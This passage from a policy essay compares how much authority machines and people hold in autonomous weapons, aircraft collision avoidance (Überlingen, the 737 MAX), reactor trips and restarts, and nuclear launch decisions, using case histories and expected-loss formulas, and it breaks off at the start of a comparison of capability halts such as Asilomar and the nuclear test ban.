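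Ray Ramos, who led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, also thinks the setting matters. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but opposes them in close ground combat, where soldiers have to infer what people intend. In August 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorized his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. The episode supports keeping a person who can answer for the decision, but it does not show that a person judges better than a machine. Ramos concedes that software that flagged contradictions might have helped.

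Nobody outside the Pentagon can show that a weapon fails the test of "appropriate" human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision missed a chance to clarify the term. Tan notes that the main alternative, "meaningful human control", is just as ambiguous. Even the directive's more exact terms leave gaps. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm hunts them down one by one, it is unclear whether a person selected those targets, or whether the officer who approved the attack would be accountable for a mistake.

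The flexible phrase about human judgment may matter less than the specific rules around it. Someone can check whether three named officials signed an approval, whether a weapon defends a ship or hunts for targets, and whether it fires at equipment or at people. Congress could add more rules that can be checked, such as a minimum of independent evidence before anyone approves a strike, without defining what judgment means in every war.

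### The four questions

Fuller automation was possible, and missile defense has used it since about 1980. For offensive weapons, Tan describes drones that are semi-autonomous only because of policy.

Officials have argued that the United States may have to develop autonomous weapons if its rivals do. Tan mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed jet skis that could eventually operate alone.

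Nobody in government has refused autonomous weapons outright. The Pentagon requires senior officials to approve them, mainly to prevent attacks that commanders did not intend. The AI company Anthropic refused them because it considered its technology unreliable, and the government punished it for refusing.

In missile defense, the human decision is mostly whether to switch the system on. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have refused to fire and had about a minute to decide, but had learned to trust the system's classification. Nobody has shown publicly who approved the strike on the school in Iran or what information that person had.

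## Aircraft collision avoidance, where the machine was given priority

Airline pilots have to follow a collision-avoidance computer even when an air traffic controller orders the opposite. Regulators adopted that rule only after two airliners nearly collided over Japan in 2001 and two aircraft collided over Germany in 2002. Both times, one crew followed the controller and the other followed the computer. These accidents happened because pilots trusted a computer too little, unlike the shooting down of the Tornado, where the Patriot crew trusted one too much.

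### How TCAS works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last defense against collision when controllers have failed to keep aircraft apart. The United States has required it on airliners since 1993 and Europe since 2000. TCAS sends out signals about once a second. Each nearby aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers such signals, replies with the aircraft's altitude, and TCAS uses the reply time to calculate the distance. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

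From a series of distances, TCAS calculates how fast two aircraft are closing, and then estimates the time left:

time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

According to slides from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, TCAS gives a spoken warning, "traffic, traffic", 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, and an instruction to the pilots 15 to 35 seconds before it. The longer times apply at high altitude. TCAS also uses distance limits to cover aircraft that drift together slowly, and it stays silent if the two will pass at safely different heights. In the German collision, the instructions came when the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 0.2 nautical miles a second, which left roughly 35 seconds.

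Pilots must not maneuver on the warning alone. The instruction that follows concerns only height. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers exchange messages so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". The pilot switches off the autopilot, starts the maneuver within five seconds and aims for 1,500 feet a minute. If that is not enough, TCAS raises the target to 2,500 feet a minute.

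So the machine senses, assesses and decides, and the pilots execute. Missile launch crews also only execute, but their orders come from a person.

### The near miss over Japan

On January 31, 2001, a controller cleared a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 to climb through the altitude of a DC-10 from the same airline, without realizing that their paths would cross. The two aircraft carried 677 people. When they were about ten miles apart, the controller told the 747 to descend. At the same moment, the onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend, according to *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), in the ACAS II Bulletin of the European air traffic organization EUROCONTROL.

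The DC-10's crew followed TCAS, while the 747's pilot followed the controller, who he assumed had taken the DC-10 into account. The 747's pilot could see the DC-10's contrail and judged that descending would solve the problem. Both aircraft therefore descended toward each other in excellent visibility, with each crew watching the other. At the last moment the DC-10 pulled up and the 747 dived beneath it. The ACAS II Bulletin estimates the gap at 130 feet, while Fullbrook (2002) reported 33 feet. The sudden movement injured 100 people on the 747 and threw a drinks cart into the ceiling.

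Investigators found that pilots can rarely judge another aircraft's motion by eye at that speed and height until it is very close. This weakens the most natural argument for letting pilots overrule TCAS, that they can look out of the window.

In June 2001 the investigators issued interim recommendations that the government review communication between pilots and controllers, improve the training of controllers, and study how pilots react to collision warnings (The Japan Times, *JAL near collision report released*, 2001). These recommendations did not settle which instruction a pilot should obey. The investigators did not ask the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, to give TCAS priority until their final report of July 2002, after two more aircraft had collided.

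### Überlingen, July 1, 2002

The aircraft were a Tupolev flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew, and a Boeing 757 carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany late at night, on paths that crossed at a right angle. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs what happened from the flight recorders, the radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

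One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft. His colleague had gone to rest, a night-shift practice that managers had tolerated for years. The remaining controller was working at two screens and on two radio frequencies, and a delayed Airbus was taking up most of his attention. Maintenance had disabled his screen's usual conflict alert and his direct telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by phone. The Zurich controller had to order a descent by 21:33:49 to keep the aircraft properly separated, but he gave the order a minute after that.

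In the Tupolev, an instructor was in command while another pilot flew. A copilot with no assigned duties sat behind them.

| Time (UTC) | Miles apart (nautical) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 9.9 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" from TCAS. |
| 21:34:49 | 8.5 | The controller starts to order the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet. The instructor tells his pilot to descend before the transmission ends. |
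| 21:34:56 | 7.1 | TCAS issues "climb" to the Tupolev, whose pilot is already pushing the nose down, and "descend" to the Boeing. |
| 21:34:58 | 6.7 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and starts down. His copilot is away from his seat. |
| 21:34:59 | 6.5 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says climb. The instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 21:35:03 | 5.7 | The controller repeats his order, then wrongly places the other aircraft to the Tupolev's right. It is on the left. |
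| 21:35:10 | 4.3 | TCAS issues "increase descent" to the Boeing, and its captain complies. |
| 21:35:19 | 2.5 | The Boeing's crew radio that they are making a TCAS descent. The controller, busy with the Airbus, does not hear them. |
| 21:35:24 | 1.5 | TCAS issues "increase climb" to the Tupolev. The copilot repeats it aloud, and the descent continues. |
| 21:35:30 | 0.4 | The Boeing's copilot urges his captain to "descend hard". |
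| 21:35:31 | 0.2 | The Tupolev's pilot pulls back sharply and applies full power. |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. All 71 people die. |

The collision would probably not have happened if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the Tupolev had climbed, the Boeing's descent would have widened the gap. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, and the controller didn't know that TCAS had issued any instructions.

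The instructor's choice was wrong, but the rules he worked under did not make that clear. The Tupolev's manual prohibited maneuvers against a TCAS instruction but also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to controllers, which a pilot could take to mean that controllers came first. ICAO's procedures left pilots free to use their best judgment. The Tupolev's pilots, unlike the Boeing's, had not practiced TCAS maneuvers in a simulator. The instructor may also not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite instruction.

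The software had a weakness too. It could reverse its instructions during an encounter, but only if the aircraft had changed places vertically and were more than 100 feet apart. The Boeing and the Tupolev descended together with less than 100 feet between their altitudes, so the software did not reverse its instructions.

### Putting TCAS above the controller

In October 2002 BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller told them. ICAO changed its rules in November 2003, according to FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would clearly endanger their aircraft. They must follow it even if they think they can see the other aircraft, and they must never maneuver in the opposite direction to the instruction.

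Giving the controller priority would also have ended the ambiguity, but TCAS issues an instruction only after the controller has already failed to keep the aircraft apart, and it has better information in the last half minute. The radar picture in Zurich refreshed every 12 seconds, so the controller could not see the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. TCAS tracked the other aircraft continuously and could coordinate with its computer. BFU accepted that a pilot should in principle have the final say, but concluded that the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give."

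Pilots can still refuse to follow the system's instructions, but American guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation warns that a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation."

Engineers then changed the software. *TCAS II version 7.1* describes two faults that EUROCONTROL had identified in the previous version. One was in the reversal logic. The other was a spoken instruction, "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which was supposed to make pilots climb or descend more slowly, but many climbed or descended faster instead. Version 7.1, whose standards date from 2008, handles reversals better when one aircraft follows another up or down. According to an FAA booklet, it also replaces the confusing phrase with "level off, level off". Europe now requires this version.

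Airbus went further in 2009 with an autopilot mode, introduced on the A380, that flies the avoidance maneuver itself. The pilots watch and can disconnect it, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop. For ACAS X, a newer family of systems, a computer works out in advance the best instruction for a vast number of situations, weighing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of a needless alarm. This replaces most of the rules that engineers used to write by hand.

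### Fighters that pull themselves up

A fighter pilot can crash into the ground after losing consciousness in a hard turn, or because he is disoriented or focused on a target and doesn't notice the ground approaching. These crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, which estimates that an automatic system can prevent 98 percent of the crashes.

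The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, as Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains. The pilot doesn't need to act but can override it. The late timing matters because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose and might turn off a system that kept interrupting them. On the F-35, the system first prompts the pilot, takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond, and then hands control back, according to Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*.

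Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee from an allied country, call sign Ocho, who passed out in an F-16 and survived because Auto GCAS flew the aircraft away from the ground. When a pilot is unconscious, reserving the decision for the pilot would leave no one to make it.

The latest public count is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved since 2014, which the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave at a conference, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), an Israeli report from December. The true total is probably higher. Lockheed Martin gives the same figures on a page whose text dates from about 2019, and they don't seem to include an F-22 pilot whose rescue over Alaska appears in Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from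 crashing in Alaska*. Adding that case would make at least 14 pilots and 13 aircraft.

Israel is also about to install Auto GCAS on its F-16s, and the US Navy will put it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2018 and 2019, automation on the new Boeing 737 MAX caused two crashes that killed 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down if a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

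On October 29, 2018, the sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 was reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain raised it with a switch on his control column, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. He countered it more than 20 times. Soon after he handed over to his first officer, the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft, but they found that they could override MCAS by cutting the electric power to the tail's motor, and they landed safely.

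By the time Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off on March 10, 2019, Boeing had told airlines to use the cutoff switches, and the pilots used them. They then had to move the tail by turning a wheel by hand, but at their speed the force of the air made this nearly impossible. They apparently restored the power to get the motor back, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

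Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. Boeing's revised software compares the readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and can't push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020.

### When priority for the machine makes sense

All three systems take over part of a pilot's job, so the difference in their records needs explaining. Lack of time is the most obvious reason to give a machine priority, but it isn't sufficient. A crew has at most 35 seconds after a TCAS instruction, too little to consult the controller, and navies automated their ships' last defenses for the same reason. A president facing a missile from a nearby submarine also has almost no time, but automatic launch could still be a bad idea.

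The cost of a mistake matters more. If TCAS issues a false instruction to climb and the crew follows it for 35 seconds at 1,500 feet a minute, the aircraft rises less than 900 feet. Adjacent flight levels are usually 1,000 feet apart, and TCAS keeps watching for other traffic. The crew then returns to its old altitude. A needless pull-up in a fighter usually costs the pilot a spoiled maneuver, though in combat it could cost more. When MCAS acted by mistake, it pushed an airliner toward the ground shortly after takeoff. (Reactor designers compare the costs of the two possible errors in much the same way.)

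A narrow task also helps, because engineers can define success exactly. TCAS has to keep two aircraft apart vertically, and Auto GCAS has to keep one from hitting the ground. Neither has to infer anyone's intentions, as a missile warning system would have to before choosing a response. MCAS also had a narrow task, but that did not help when its only source of information was wrong.

Both successful systems, TCAS and Auto GCAS, have been tested extensively. To stress-test TCAS, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) analyzed about 8.4 million simulated encounters between pairs of aircraft, some of them somewhat more extreme than typical flights. Auto GCAS performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure before testing ended in 2010, according to Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that runs its fighters. By contrast, before the first MAX crash, Boeing had not tested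 how crews would cope with a failed sensor that set off MCAS and several confusing cockpit alarms together.

Tests still miss some faults. Analysts found both faults in the earlier TCAS software by studying recorded flights and incident reports. Pilots receive TCAS instructions often enough for engineers to learn from the failures, most of which hurt nobody, but an automatic nuclear launch system would have no comparable record.

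TCAS did not malfunction at Überlingen, but its instructions made the situation worse because only one crew followed them. Following TCAS can be more dangerous than not having it if the other crew might disobey, so the rules had to clearly require every pilot to follow it.

### The four questions

Fuller automation was possible, and people adopted it in several steps. Engineers could probably have connected TCAS to autopilots well before Airbus did. Auto GCAS entered service in 2014 after nearly three decades of research.

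Japanese and German investigators proposed giving TCAS priority over controllers, and ICAO agreed within about 16 months of the collision. The Air Force chose automatic recovery for its fighters because pilots kept flying undamaged aircraft into the ground.

No one seems to have permanently refused to give the machine priority. Before 2003, ICAO's rules protected pilots' freedom to choose whether to follow its instructions. ICAO removed most of that freedom after two accidents showed the danger of some pilots following the instructions while others did not. On most airliners, pilots still fly the avoidance maneuver by hand.

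Pilots can override TCAS and Auto GCAS in practice, though the rules now discourage airline crews from doing so. Controllers lose their authority over an aircraft's altitude while its crew is following TCAS. The 737 MAX crews could in theory override the automation, but the first crew to crash did not know about the system that was pushing the nose down, and the second could not turn the manual trim wheel.

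## Reactor protection: automatic shutdown, human restart

A nuclear reactor can shut itself down within seconds without anyone's approval, but people have to decide when to start it again. This is asymmetric automation, in which machines may take the safe or reversible action alone, while people decide on the dangerous or irreversible one. The power company loses some electricity output in a needless shutdown, but a failure to shut down in time can melt the core.

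### Four channels and a vote

A reactor protection system compares readings such as power, pressure and water level with preset limits. If a reading passes its limit, the system "trips" the reactor by dropping control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training manual, describes a design with four separate channels, each with its own sensors. The reactor trips if any two channels detect the same problem, such as power above 106.5 percent of the normal maximum.

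With only one channel, a dead sensor could prevent a needed trip. Engineers could add a second channel and let either one trip the reactor, but then a fault in either one could cause a needless shutdown. Requiring two votes out of three protects against a single failure of either kind. The fourth channel mainly lets engineers take one out of service for testing and still have two-out-of-three voting.

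The table compares these arrangements using invented numbers. Each channel has a 1 percent chance of missing a real danger and a 1 percent chance of reporting a false one, and the channels fail independently. The paired arrangement, from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, divides four sensors into two pairs and needs a vote from each pair.

| Arrangement | Missed trips per million real dangers | False trips per million checks without danger |
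|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Either of two | 100 | 19,900 |
| Two of three | 298 | 298 |
| One from each of two pairs | 200 | 396 |
| Two of four | 4 | 592 |

Two-of-four voting misses by far the fewest dangers, but it shuts the reactor down needlessly about twice as often as two-of-three voting. This tradeoff is worthwhile if a missed shutdown is much worse than an unnecessary one.

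Electric coils hold the rods above the core, and a trip cuts power to the coils so that the rods drop. The rods also drop if the protection system loses all its power, much as American bombers turned back unless they received a "go" word. Losing one of the system's four power supplies neither causes a trip nor prevents one.

The limit on power works asymmetrically too. It normally stays about 10 percentage points above the reactor's current power and follows it down automatically. When power rises, an operator has to press buttons to raise the limit, or the reactor eventually trips.

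Operators can also trip the reactor by hand, but restarting it takes more people. The eCFR's *Technical specifications*, part of the US federal regulations, requires a company whose reactor exceeds a safety limit to shut it down, review the cause and wait for the NRC to authorize a restart. Engineers must set the automatic trips to act before the reactor reaches a safety limit, so the company can usually approve the restart itself after an ordinary trip.

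### Half an hour before anyone has to act

Reactor designers try not to depend on people at the start of an emergency. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says safety systems should be able to handle a fault without human help for about 30 minutes after they signal it to the operators. For example, a plant should have enough cooling water that nobody needs to add more during that time.

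ONR reasons that operators are most likely to make mistakes right after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and facing many alarms at once. The 30-minute figure is a design rule that forces engineers to build large enough systems, and it does not come from a systematic study of how long operators need. Companies still have to show that their operators have time for each task. ONR allows some exceptions, such as letting a crane driver react sooner, because the driver is already paying attention and the right response is always to stop.

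During the 30 minutes, operators may start a safety system early or try to fix one that has failed. They should not be able to switch off or weaken a system that is responding correctly to a current danger signal.

An American president might have about 12 minutes to decide on a launch, a period in which reactor designers try to avoid relying on anyone's judgment.

### Salem: the automatic trip fails

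On February 25, 1983, operators were starting up Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey when the water in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system sent a valid shutdown signal, but neither of the two circuit breakers opened, although opening either one would have cut power to the control rods. The reactor was at 12 percent power, and operators shut it down by hand 25 seconds later, according to the NRC.

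Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The automatic signal used only one, which had stuck, while the manual switch used both. The NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983) lists wear from frequent use as the most probable cause of the sticking and says poor lubrication would have made the wear worse. The plant had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them.

The operators acted fast enough. In the worst case that the NRC examined, they would have had about a minute and a half to shut off the turbine before pressure exceeded the design limits. They "neither understood nor trusted" the indicators showing that a trip was needed, so they checked the state of the plant themselves and decided to shut it down. They did not realize for about 30 minutes that the automatic system had failed.

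The same breakers had failed three days earlier, and nobody had noticed. On February 22 a supervisor ordered a manual trip after an electrical failure, and an operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back. The breakers had failed to respond to an automatic signal about three seconds before the manual trip, according to the plant's account in the NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1983). Staff investigated the reason for the manual trip, missed the breaker failure, and restarted the plant, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*. The company found the first failure only on February 26, when it reread the computer printout after questions from the NRC.

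Salem is often cited as a case of operators rescuing a plant, and on February 25 they did. The restart after February 22 is more troubling. The people responsible for checking the plant had no formal procedure for the review, and they approved the restart without noticing that the plant's main protection did not work.

In July 1983 the NRC, in *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), told companies to make sure they fully understood the cause of an unscheduled shutdown before restarting. The NRC also wanted the automatic signal to use both devices on breakers like Salem's. At Salem itself, two senior licensed staff now had to review the records and interview the crew. The operations manager could approve a restart if the cause was clear and all the equipment had worked. Otherwise a safety committee had to examine the case before the general manager decided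 whether to restart.

The NRC also told Salem's operators to trip the reactor whenever the indicators showed that an automatic trip was due, without first evaluating the whole plant. It accepted that this would cause some unnecessary shutdowns. Training took longer to fix. When the NRC checked five operators' test papers, only one correctly listed all seven steps for tripping the reactor.

### Three Mile Island: operators cut back the cooling

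Four years before Salem, operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania overrode automatic protection that was working. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The chain reaction had stopped, but the fuel still needed cooling because reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically, adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute.

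The operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system, and thought the system had too much water and might be "going solid", or filling completely. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that they cut the flow from the pumps to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and severely damaged. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. The accident caused no injuries or deaths, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* by the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group.

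The Kemeny Commission nevertheless rejected "operator error" as the fundamental cause and examined what had confused the operators. They had learned to keep the water in the pressurizer at a certain level, which was the wrong thing to do in this accident.

ONR's current rule would probably have prevented the operators from cutting the flow so early. But a similar rule would have been disastrous on the Boeing 737 MAX, where pilots needed to switch off MCAS. ONR's rule protects only a "correct" safety action, and people in an emergency may not know whether an action is correct. Preventing them from overriding the machine makes sense if its mistakes are much less harmful than theirs, which is probably the case when the machine's mistake is to supply unneeded cooling water.

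### Weighing the two errors

A formula shows when acting on a signal is worth the risk of a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, given the signal. L_false is the loss from acting when there is no danger, and L_miss is the loss from failing to act when there is.

Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L_false, because the action is a mistake only if the signal is false. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L_miss. Acting is therefore the better choice when

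p × L_miss > (1 − p) × L_false

which rearranges to

p > L_false ÷ (L_false + L_miss)

Suppose, for illustration, that a false shutdown costs $1 million and a serious accident costs $10 billion. The threshold is then $1 million divided by $10.001 billion, or about 1 in 10,000, so the reactor should trip even if 9,990 out of every 10,000 such signals are false.

False actions can cost more than that. Some reactors have a backup system that stops the chain reaction by injecting a neutron absorber. The NRC once estimated that accidental injections would cost a plant between $200,000 and $8 million over its lifetime in cleanup and lost operation. Even if a single false action cost $8 million, the threshold would rise only to about 1 in 1,250.

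A person could apply this formula as well as a machine could. Automating a reactor trip makes sense because a person would rarely decide differently. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, to justify holding off, an operator would have to become more than 99.99 percent sure within seconds that the signal was false.

For a restart, the costs are reversed. Restarting with a dangerous fault could lead to the $10 billion accident, while waiting another day might cost $1 million. On those figures, the plant should stay shut until the chance of such an accident is below about 1 in 10,000. People have time to investigate and may need it. The sensors at Salem worked on February 22, but someone still had to read the printout and ask why the breakers had stayed closed.

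### The same formula for a missile launch

Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and that the warning system never misses an attack but gives one false alarm every 1,000 days. These numbers are invented, though serious alarms came more often than that in the United States in 1979 and 1980. Bayes' rule, which combines the chance of an event with the reliability of the evidence for it, gives the probability that an alarm is real:

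0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.001

Over a billion days there would be about 1,000 attacks and a million false alarms, so about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. That probability is ten times the reactor's threshold, so a machine that used the same threshold would launch.

The threshold for a launch is much higher because the losses are different. L_false is the loss from starting a nuclear war by mistake, and L_miss is the loss from waiting when an attack is real. If submarines can still retaliate, L_miss is mainly the loss of the land-based missiles, because a launch would not prevent the damage from the attack itself. If a mistaken war is 100 times as bad as losing those missiles, the threshold is 100 ÷ 101, or about 99 percent. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 99.9 percent.

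Waiting through a real attack is worse if no other forces would survive, because the country could no longer retaliate, and an enemy who knew this might be more willing to attack. But even if waiting through a real attack were only as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake, launching would make sense only if the alarm were more than 50 percent likely to be real. If such an alarm is real once in 1,000 times, waiting would have to be at least about 1,000 times as bad to justify launching.

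The formula doesn't rule out automatic launch in principle, because better evidence could change the result. If a second, fully independent sensor had the same rate of false alarms, a warning from both on the same day would be real half the time. With a third such sensor, a warning from all three on the same day would be real 99.9 percent of the time, which is above the 99 percent threshold.

In practice, sensors may not fail independently. Salem had two breakers, either of which could have tripped the reactor, and poor maintenance disabled both. Suppose one in 100 false alarms has a cause that triggers all three missile sensors at once. The probability that a triple alarm is real then drops from 99.9 percent to about 9 percent. Nobody can measure the rate of such shared failures well, because they are rare and an enemy might cause one deliberately.

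The chance of attack also rises in a severe crisis, perhaps to one in 1,000 per day. Officers would then have better reason to believe an alarm from one sensor, but about half of such alarms would still be false.

### Dangerous shutdowns and false alarms

Asymmetric automation needs a safe action for the machine to take, and stopping is not always safe. American rules for plants that reprocess nuclear fuel require a shutdown or other corrective action when the plant exceeds a safety limit, unless this would "further reduce the margin of safety". At Salem, at least one operator questioned an instruction to shut off the turbine before confirming that the reactor had tripped, because the turbine was helping to remove heat. An airliner cannot stop in midair, so TCAS has to choose a maneuver. Shutting down an AI system could also be unsafe if people depend on what it is doing.

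Frequent false trips also tempt people to disable the protection. In the NRC manual's design, a technician can turn a key to block one kind of trip in one channel during testing. Someone with several keys could block it in several channels, so the plant allows only one key for each kind of trip.

Operators can gradually lose trust in a protection system even when it works as designed. After the Salem failures, tests showed that a signal shorter than ten milliseconds could light the trip alarm without tripping the reactor. This behavior was intended, but it gave operators some reason to doubt the alarm.

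The cost of a false action should include these effects. Suppose each false trip makes people slightly more likely to ignore or disable the system, adding a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 billion accident later. That adds an expected $1 million and doubles the cost of the false trip in the example. The threshold would still be low, at about 1 in 5,000, but reducing false alarms would be worth twice as much.

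### The four questions

Reactor designers were able to automate shutdown more fully, and they did. Engineers could probably automate much of a restart as well, but there seems to have been no prominent proposal to let a power reactor restart itself after a trip.

The NRC has kept people in charge of restarts because someone needs to find out what went wrong, and because another day of waiting does far less harm than an accident. British regulators want automatic protection against fast-developing faults because people make mistakes under stress.

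Reactors may soon rely even less on operators. Optional American rules took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* explains that the rules create a class of plants that can meet safety standards without any human action during an accident. Operators of these plants must still be qualified to shut the reactor down, according to the text of the rules on CustomsMobile.

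Operators can still trip a reactor themselves, and at Salem they did so successfully. By February 1983 the restart review there had become a formality, and the NRC had to strengthen it. The newer rules specify who must approve a restart, but they don't show how often reviewers have refused one.

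## Limits on automation compared with halts on capability

An autonomy limit is less demanding than a capability halt because the government can keep improving the machine, so one would expect the limit to last longer. The eight cases provide some support for this, though less than a quick count suggests.

| Case | Was fuller automation possible? | Did anyone propose it? | Who declined, and why? | Did people keep real power? |
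|---|---|---|---|---|
| American launch on warning | Yes, from about the early 1970s | Garwin, in part; no known government proposal | Officials who feared false alarms or wanted to protect presidential authority | Duty officers did; no alarm has tested a president |
| American launch procedures | Probably, for decades | No known proposal for a machine; Furtherance fixed the response in advance | Johnson, who feared an inflexible order | The president did; launch crews have little |
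| Soviet Perimeter | Probably, by the mid-1980s | Yes, with a party secretary's approval | Probably the General Staff, for unclear reasons | Unknown |
| Automatic retaliation | In principle | Lowther and McGiffin, from outside the chain of command | The Pentagon, which doubted AI in this role | Yes, but a president may have only minutes |
| Government pledges | In principle | Almost nobody | Seven governments, most without giving reasons | Officially; no nuclear crisis has tested it |
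| Autonomous weapons | Yes, and navies have used it since about 1980 | Yes, for speed and to keep up with rivals | No government office outright; Anthropic, over reliability | Often little |
| Collision avoidance | Yes | Japanese and German investigators | Nobody, in the end | Pilots can override, but the rules discourage it |
| Reactor protection | Yes for shutdown, probably for restart | Yes for shutdown; no prominent proposal for restart | Regulators kept people in charge of restarts, because waiting is cheap | Yes for shutdown; at Salem the restart review had become a formality |

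In every case, people could have automated more at the start than they did. The cases differed mainly in what people feared. Officials who thought about nuclear launch feared that a false alarm would lead to a launch nobody could take back. Aviation regulators came to fear that pilots would ignore a machine that had better information than they did.

Five of the eight rows concern whether to launch nuclear weapons, and four of those five are wholly or partly about the United States. The eight rows cover only four kinds of decision. People kept control of nuclear launches and reactor restarts. They gave up approval of individual shots in much of missile defense and most of the pilot's discretion in collision avoidance.

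### Three halts on capability

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to join a temporary halt on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. They worried, for example, that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape from a laboratory. Scientists seem to have complied. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the halt with safety precautions graded by risk, while still ruling out the most dangerous experiments.

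The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. The United States had given up its program in 1969, partly because officials saw little military use for it. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

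The major powers have done better at giving up nuclear test explosions. The Soviet Union stopped in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996, the year countries concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. By then they had set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The treaty has 188 signatures, and Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that a 179th country recently ratified it. It is still not in force because nine countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea has tested them six times.

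A test halt makes radically new warhead designs hard to trust, but it doesn't stop a government from building warheads or better missiles. The current halt is also under strain. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. President Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. Washington specifically alleges that China set off a very small explosion in June 2020, but the Arms Control Association considers the seismic evidence inconclusive. In October 2026, the association reported that no country was yet openly violating the treaty.

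The next table compares these halts with three of the autonomy limits.

| Rule | How long it has lasted | Who kept it | What rivalry did to it | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
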